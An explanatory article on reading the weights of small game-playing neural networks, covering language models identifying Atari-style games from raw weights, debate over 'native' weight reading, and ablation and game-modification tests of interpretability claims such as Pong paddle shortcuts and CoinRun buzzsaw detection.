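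**The asteroid.** The player controls an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, which patrols the bottom row and fires upwards. The asteroid drops one cell every other step, can't move up, and has to dodge the bullets. Astra recovered the layout in all three runs. It described a goal on the bottom row that the agent reaches by moving down and sideways past moving hazards. It also noticed that "up" has the same effect as doing nothing, which no norm map could show because the map leaves out the weights that lead to the moves.

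Astra did not identify the ship as the source of the hazards. The network might not contain this information, so the miss may not be a failure of reading. The network has to respond to where bullets are now and perhaps predict where they will be next, which it can do equally well whether they come from the ship or appear out of nowhere. One should check whether a network could play well without learning a rule before faulting a reader for missing it.

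All three runs called the game Frogger. The name was wrong, but Astra's description of the game was almost exactly right. Goworek and colleagues leave open whether Astra has a habit of answering "Frogger" or the layout resembles that game.

**Whac-A-Mole.** Astra found the nine holes in a three-by-three grid, recognised that some held something dangerous, and named the game in every run, which it had failed to do with the less-trained, six-hole network. But it misunderstood the central action, thinking that the agent collects a mole by stepping on it. In this version, the player walks to a mole and whacks it by choosing "no-op", which means "do nothing" in other games.

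It also concluded that the agent avoids "no-op", because this move has the lowest bias of all the outputs. A low bias does make a move unlikely by default, but one would also expect a low bias for a move that is useful only when the player is standing on a mole. Suppose "no-op" has a bias of -2 and the four ordinary moves have scores of 0. The network then chooses "no-op" about 3% of the time. If a hidden unit adds 5 to the "no-op" score when the player and a mole are in the same hole, the probability rises to 83%.

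Unlike the source of the asteroid's hazards, this rule must be in the weights if the network scores regularly. To find it, a reader has to notice units that respond to the agent and a mole at the same hole, then follow their effect through the later layers to "no-op". A norm map shows the agent and the moles in separate grids and doesn't connect them to a move. Astra's mistake is therefore one we would expect from a model that reads the layout well but doesn't trace how the positions affect the choice of move.

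In the third game, a shooter, the player stays on the middle row. "Up" and "down" fire shots at targets that appear on the top and bottom rows and then dive at the player. A shot that misses wraps around the screen and can hit the player from the other side.

Two of Astra's three runs described the targets as things to catch, and compared the game to Asterix, an Atari game in which the player collects objects that cross the screen. The third run noticed that the agent never leaves its row, yet "up" and "down" have strong, specialised weights. Astra concluded that these actions fire at targets above and below instead of moving the agent, and described the game as "a two-directional shooting gallery". It presented this as an inference and gave it a confidence of 64%.

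This is the best evidence that Astra can work out a rule of a game and not only its layout. Astra combined the agent's position, which the norm map shows, with the weights for the moves, which the map does not show. But two runs had the same numbers and did not connect them, and no run discovered that shots wrap around the screen. A network can learn to avoid an incoming shot without distinguishing its own shots from an enemy's, so here too it is unclear how much Astra could have learned from the weights.

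These games also show why the number of correct names is a poor measure of understanding. Astra scored three out of three on Whac-A-Mole, although it misunderstood how the player scores, and zero out of three on the asteroid game, where it missed only where the bullets come from. In the one run on the shooter where Astra worked out the shooting, it made up a description instead of naming a known game. It would be fairer to list each game's rules in advance and mark the reader's description against them, leaving out any rule that a network could play well without learning.

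Qwen did much worse on the new games. It found the three-by-three grid of holes in 3 of 10 runs, and in 2 of 10 it worked out that the shooter moves back and forth along one row. No run produced an accurate description of a game.

### How much the channel labels help

A reader who knows which channel contains the agent and which contains the rewards already has part of the answer. Breakout and the asteroid game both have a band along the bottom row of one channel, and without labels the two bands could look much the same. The band marks the paddle in Breakout, where it is in the agent's channel, and the target in the asteroid game, where it is in the reward channel.

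Ahmed tested Opus 5.5 on networks with much less informative labels. They were image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. The prompt described their input channels only as red, green and blue and did not name the classes, and Opus could not use tools or run the networks. It correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 90% and 92% confidence. But it also answered CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and it misidentified a satellite-image classifier that was more than 99% accurate as a classifier of CIFAR-10 animals.

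When Ahmed shuffled the weights of a CIFAR-10 network, Opus 5.5 still gave CIFAR-10 as its best guess, although its confidence fell to 45%. The number of inputs and outputs probably revealed the dataset, because shuffling doesn't change either. The MIT group avoided this kind of clue by using the same format for every game.

Another of Ahmed's tests separated what the model found in the weights from what it had memorized. CIFAR-10 has ten classes in a standard order, with vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus 5.5 correctly grouped these four outputs but named them by the standard order, so it called the airplane output "bird". Astra may also have found a real pattern and given it a familiar name when it called the asteroid game Frogger.

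The comparison with games has limits. Ahmed's networks begin with 3×3 convolutional filters, which don't record where objects appear on the screen, so the model couldn't have read a layout from them even with better labels. Most of the results also come from single runs, and Ahmed used a different reader from the MIT group. For these reasons, Ahmed says the study doesn't refute the MIT results.

A direct test would give Astra the same game networks with the channels labelled only by number. A stricter version would swap two of the labels and check whether Astra's description of the game changed to match. Some evidence suggests that models can manage without labels. Opus 5.5 and Astra worked out the 10×10 grid of a Breakout network from its weights when the prompt did not describe the game, but that network was much sparser and Astra had written it.

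### The dispute over native reading

The title of the MIT post claims that language models can "natively" read and write the weights of neural networks. The game experiment supports a simple version of this claim, because Astra, a general-purpose model, named the games without code, special training or watching the networks play. It no longer succeeded when the weights were shuffled.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, objected in a blog post that none of this is superhuman. As Goworek and colleagues report, he showed that a few lines of NumPy turn the first layer into a heatmap that people can read. If `W1` holds the first-layer weights as 32 rows of 500 numbers, with the channels in order, one line calculates all five norm maps:

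`np.sqrt((W1**2).sum(axis=0)).reshape(5, 10, 10)`

Both sides can be right about the four original games. Astra found the layout in a list of 17,000 numbers, which is hard for a person without a computer, but a person with a laptop could have seen it in seconds. Goedecke's point counts against the idea that Astra understands weights in a way that people can't. It doesn't show that reading them as text is trivial, and Goworek and colleagues say explicitly that it is not.

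Matthew Honnibal, another software developer, objected that the post uses "natively reading weights" for very different set-ups. Only three of its experiments rely on the raw weights alone, while all those on language models let Astra use Python. His objection hardly affects the game experiment, which allowed no tools, but it does limit what readers can conclude from the post as a whole. Astra succeeded with a small game network without tools and with language models using code, but neither result shows that it could analyse a language model by reading the weights directly.

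Neel Nanda, who researches mechanistic interpretability (the study of how trained networks produce their outputs), was more positive. He called the work cool, but thought it best to see it as Astra being surprisingly good at "old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky". On this view, Astra studies a small network as a human researcher would, by looking for structure in the weights, working out which inputs matter and forming a hypothesis about the behaviour. The run in which Astra discovered the shooting fits this description well.

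The source of the ability is also uncertain. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, told Hindustan Times that Astra could probably do this only because it had been trained on earlier human experiments of the same kind. Goworek and colleagues found that models quickly got better at reading weights. Opus 4.5 mostly guessed, while Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, identified 28 of 29 networks. The researchers suspect that the improvement came from further training of existing models, perhaps on programming tasks. Neither explanation has direct evidence, because AI companies publish little about how they train their models.

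Goworek and colleagues conclude that language models can read small networks, but that at present this mostly means reading the layout of the input layer. Their study was small and quick. Most of its results come from one to five runs, and Opus 5.5 and Astra, two of the models under test, wrote most of the code, which nobody has independently reviewed. The post's four networks are now public, so future language models may encounter them in training. If they do, a correct answer about one of these networks will be less convincing than a correct answer about a new one.

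The main disagreement is about how far Astra goes beyond the norm map. Astra needed information from later layers to notice that "up" does nothing in the asteroid game and to infer, once, that "up" fires a shot in the shooter. But it misread the "no-op" move in Whac-A-Mole, which a network must use to score. The researchers worry about this kind of error because an audit has to establish what a network will do, and Astra had the wrong idea of how the player hits the moles even though it knew where all nine were.

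## Testing a reading by changing the network or the game

Blocking the "no-op" output of the Whac-A-Mole network would have stopped it from scoring. A few games played this way would have been enough to refute Astra's idea that the player collects moles by stepping on them. A reading of weights can be tested like this once it predicts what will happen after a particular change.

### From a caption to a prediction

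In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) recommend a standard three-part form for claims about game-playing agents: what stands out in the picture, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. They devised this form for saliency maps, but it also suits pictures of weights.

Suppose a Pong unit's image has a bright track from the top centre of the screen down to the right edge. The full reading is that the unit becomes active when the ball falls along this line and, through a negative outgoing weight, moves the paddle down to meet it. If this is right, removing the unit should make the player miss more balls on that line and hardly any more elsewhere. The caption "tracks a falling ball" gives no such prediction because it leaves out the unit's effect on the paddle.

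In a network with one hidden layer, the part about the unit's activity needs no experiment. One can calculate the activity from the image and the difference frames of a falling ball. The immediate effect of removing unit $k$ is also simple arithmetic, because the number that goes into $\sigma$ changes from $z$ to

$$z' = z - w_{2,k}\,h_k.$$

Suppose the outgoing weight is -0.8 and the activity is 1.5, so the unit contributes -1.2. If $z$ is -0.5 with the unit in place, the probability of "up" is 0.38, and removing the unit raises it to 0.67. The paddle now tends to go the wrong way. But if many other units also push the paddle down and $z$ is -4, the probability only rises from 0.02 to 0.06, and the player still catches the ball. The unit contributes the same amount in both cases, so the caption can be right even if removing the unit doesn't affect play. When other units may have the same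 effect, removing all the units with similar tracks together is a better test.

How many balls the player then misses is something only play can show. The percentages below are invented, and each stands for 1,000 balls.

| Balls returned | Falling along the track | Falling elsewhere | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Unit removed | 62% | 88% | 89% |
| A different unit removed (average of 20) | 86% | 87% | 87% |

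If the caption is right, the player should lose many points on the track and few elsewhere, as in the middle row. If the player had lost 28 points in every column, the unit would clearly matter but the caption would be wrong. The differences of one or two points could be due to chance, since their standard errors are about that size.

The bottom row is needed because removing almost anything from a network may hurt it a little. The 20 comparison units should have about as much influence as the tested unit, for instance by Asiaee's score, because units picked at random may do nothing. If the tested unit were no different from the other 20, removing it would have a 1 in 21 chance of causing the largest loss on the track.

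Setting a unit's activity to zero can also give a misleading result. A unit that is active on most frames, whatever the ball does, pushes the paddle steadily downward. Without that push, the paddle drifts upward and misses mainly falling balls, which seems to confirm the reading. Holding the unit at its average activity keeps the steady push and removes only the unit's response to the screen.

A narrower test is to keep the unit and zero only the weights along its track. The control is to zero equally many weights of similar size elsewhere in the same image. The reverse test is also useful, keeping the track and zeroing the thousands of other weights. If play gets worse, some of the faint weights affected play in a way the caption omits, such as by helping to detect where the paddle is.

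Setting a region's weights to zero for all 200 units has exactly the same effect as blanking that part of the input, because every product $W_{ki}x_i$ from the region is zero either way. One can therefore run this test by changing either the network or the screen.

The remaining option is to leave the network alone and change the game, for example by moving the ball's whole path ten cells to the left. Atrey and colleagues distinguish changes to the state of the game from distortions such as blurring, which produce screens the game could never show. They also warn against "fat-hand" changes, which alter more than the experimenter intended. Moving the ball's path also changes its distance from the paddle, so a drop in performance might be due to that distance and not the track.

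### A hand-written network translated into code

The fullest check of a reading so far used a Breakout-playing network whose weights Astra wrote directly, without training, in a single reply from the game's description and source code. Goworek and colleagues gave these weights, along with the game's rules and code, to Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra, and asked each model to translate the network into a Python program. The models could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run any layer of the network on an input or simulate the game. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four.

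Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, both averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network. A program that differed from the network in one state out of 10,000 would, on average, have disagreed with it about five times in a test of this size.

The two models described the same mechanism. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are non-zero, and it uses only six of its 32 first-layer units. Two of the six follow the ball's direction. The other four predict the column where the ball will land, including bounces off the walls, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so in practice its units are either off or fully on. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, which get hit because the player keeps returning the ball.

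This account also matches the design that Astra described when it wrote the network, so it can be checked against a known answer. Two further results suggest that the models did not simply write a sensible Breakout program from the rules. The same models translated networks by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5 that scored 336, 14 and 1, and their programs reproduced these networks' moves in every state tested, including the bad moves. When the researchers withheld all information about the game, the models' programs still reproduced the outputs of Astra's network in every board situation. Only an instruction stopped the models from running the network, but another agent checked afterwards and found no breach.

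A picture of the first-layer weights would show part of the mechanism. The map for the brick channel should be blank, and weights of exactly zero, unlike small ones, prove that an input has no effect. Most of the unit images should be blank too. How the network predicts the landing column is harder to see, because that depends on how the second layer combines the four units.

Trained networks lack these conveniences. In a network trained with PPO on the same game, nearly all the weights are non-zero, with a median size of 0.08 and none as large as 9. In principle, such a network can be translated into rules, because for each combination of active and inactive ReLU units the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. But six first-layer units have at most 64 combinations, while 32 have more than four billion and Karpathy's 200 have about $10^{60}$. Most of these never occur in play. There is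 no reason to expect those that do occur to reduce to a page of Python, because training doesn't start with a plan and assign a unit to each part. Goworek and colleagues report translations only of networks that language models wrote.

### Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

Tests on trained agents are less complete, but one overturned a reading that had seemed obvious. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built Pong players that choose their moves using named quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and then turned each player into a decision tree that a person can follow. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

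The strategy works because the built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996, which leaves about 0.8% of the variance unexplained. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels that a paddle can cover, the opponent's position predicts it to within about 4 pixels, a quarter of the height of the player's own paddle (16 pixels). The ball also flickers on the Atari screen, which may make the paddle the more dependable cue.

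Delfosse and colleagues then tried ordinary convolutional agents in a version of Pong where the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of such agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents watched the ball and aimed past the opponent.

An invisible opponent also produces screens that did not appear in training, so the unfamiliar input could explain some of the collapse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the game that avoids most of this problem. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, a program overwrites the opponent's height in the game's memory with its previous value, so the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Each frame still looks like ordinary Pong,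 and the game is no harder, but the opponent's height no longer shows where the ball will arrive. Agents trained on the normal game did worse in this version too.

Delfosse and colleagues also showed that the shortcut is unnecessary by retraining their decision-tree players with the opponent removed from the list of objects. The new players averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. They mostly won with steep vertical shots.

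Pictures of the first layer could not have revealed this in the convolutional agents, because the same filters pass over both paddles. In a fully connected player like Karpathy's, a weight-norm map might show a bright strip where the opponent's paddle moves, but an agent that uses the opponent only to aim its shots could have the same strip. Zeroing the strip's weights would distinguish the two kinds of agent if one counts the balls returned as well as the points won, because an agent that only aims by the opponent would still reach the ball. Karpathy's player receives difference frames, which show only what moves, so the motionless opponent and the invisible one would give it identical input while the ball approaches.

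Blüml and colleagues extended the approach to 17 games and about 30 changes, most of them simplifications. For example, they stopped the cars in Freeway and removed the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player in Kangaroo. They chose simplifications because an agent that does worse on a harder game has not necessarily learned anything wrong. Agents from every algorithm they tested performed significantly worse over the whole set of changes, although those trained with IMPALA still averaged above the human level. In a separate study, 128 people practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then adapted to the changes far better than the agents did.

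These losses are weaker evidence about any particular mechanism than the Pong result, because they show only that an agent depended on something the change removed, not what it was. In Pong, the cue was known from the decision tree before anyone hid it.

### Saliency explanations that failed their tests

Researchers rarely test explanations of this kind directly. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Forty were explanations of the agent's behaviour, and only three were supported by additional or more direct experimental evidence.

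Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations using versions of Atari games in which they could set the position of every object. One was the popular idea that Breakout agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. Saliency maps like those of Greydanus and colleagues, where the tunnel stands out, seem to support it. If the agent recognises tunnels, the bright area on the map should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall of bricks sideways to check. The saliency around the tunnel grew weaker when they moved the wall left and stronger when they moved it right, and it didn't follow the tunnel properly even when they moved the ball and paddle too.

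The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was. The researchers compared saliency maps, not the paddle's moves, so the agent may still have been good at aiming for a tunnel in the usual place. For a fully connected network, a picture of the weights could have raised this doubt earlier than a saliency map. A tunnel-shaped patch on one side of the screen, with only speckle on the other, would suggest a skill tied to one location. The agent's network was convolutional, so its filters could not have shown this.

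In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The game is deterministic, so the agent might have been using the score to track its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes altered the rewards the agent collected, usually because it died early, so the display affected its play. But the saliency of the score hardly changed, and the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 across the conditions.

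A norm map of a fully connected Amidar player would probably be bright around the score, because the changing digits cause updates to those weights during training. This would suggest that the player relies on the score but could not confirm it, since the weights are the same whatever score is displayed. Karpathy's player can't learn to rely on the score, because his crop removes the top of the screen, where Pong shows it.

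The last explanation was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. The researchers got this impression from watching the saliency maps. Measurements from 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. For one of the five enemies, saliency rose somewhat at short distances, with a correlation of -0.275. When the researchers moved that enemy nearer and farther themselves, the correlation was only -0.028. Measuring recorded play takes less work than changing the game, and here it was nearly enough to reject the idea.

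### Making an agent blind to buzzsaws

Hiding an object tests whether an agent needs to see it. Editing the weights can test whether a particular part of the network detects the object, and whether that part does anything else. The clearest example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to jump over buzzsaws and dodge enemies to reach a coin. The game generates every level at random.

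Researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers and looked for patterns of activity in the third layer that matched objects in the game. If $v$ is the pattern for buzzsaws, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{v\,v^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

which deletes the part of the signal that lies along $v$ and lets the rest through. Each pattern was almost entirely one channel, so the edit nearly amounts to zeroing all the weights that leave that channel. The researchers made a similar edit for enemies moving left. They ran every network on 10,000 levels and counted the levels it failed, by cause.

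| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit damaged the predicted ability and barely affected the others. Failures from right-moving enemies also rose after the second edit, but enemies can turn round, so the same blindness may have caused the increase. Removing the buzzsaw pattern caused only about 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and a caption that called this pattern "the buzzsaw detector" would overstate its role.

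The first layer would have been a poor place to look. It has 16 filters of 7×7 pixels, and the network seems mostly to have memorised small combinations of colours there that identify the game's few graphics. A picture of these filters might show a fragment of a buzzsaw's colours, but not that later layers treat the fragment as a danger.

The third layer also seemed easier to read when the training levels were more varied. Two researchers rated about 84% of the patterns as interpretable in networks trained on 100,000 levels, but about 20% in networks trained on 100 levels. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers regard the link with variety as highly unproven. If the link holds, a game that always has the same layout may produce networks that are harder to interpret, even when its screen is simpler.

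### A procedure for a sound reading

For a network whose first layer is fully connected, a careful reading could go as follows.

1. Draw every unit's image in the correct input order and on a common scale centred on zero. Print the outgoing weights beside the images, and make the same pictures from the untrained network and from shuffled weights.
2. Write the claim out in full: what is visible in the image, which screens make the unit active, and what its activity does to the move.
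3. Calculate the unit's activity on recorded screens, including screens where it should be silent. Drop or revise the claim if the numbers don't fit.
4. Before changing anything, note which situations should get worse without the unit and which should stay the same.
5. Hold the unit at its average activity, or zero the weights in the region that the claim concerns. Do the same to randomly chosen units or regions of similar strength, and compare the results on the same game situations.
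6. If nothing happens, remove similar units together before giving up the claim.
7. Change the game so that the supposed cue separates from anything that usually moves with it, as the motionless opponent does in Pong. Choose a change that doesn't make the game harder.
8. Repeat the test on networks with other random starts before claiming anything about the game or the learning algorithm in general.
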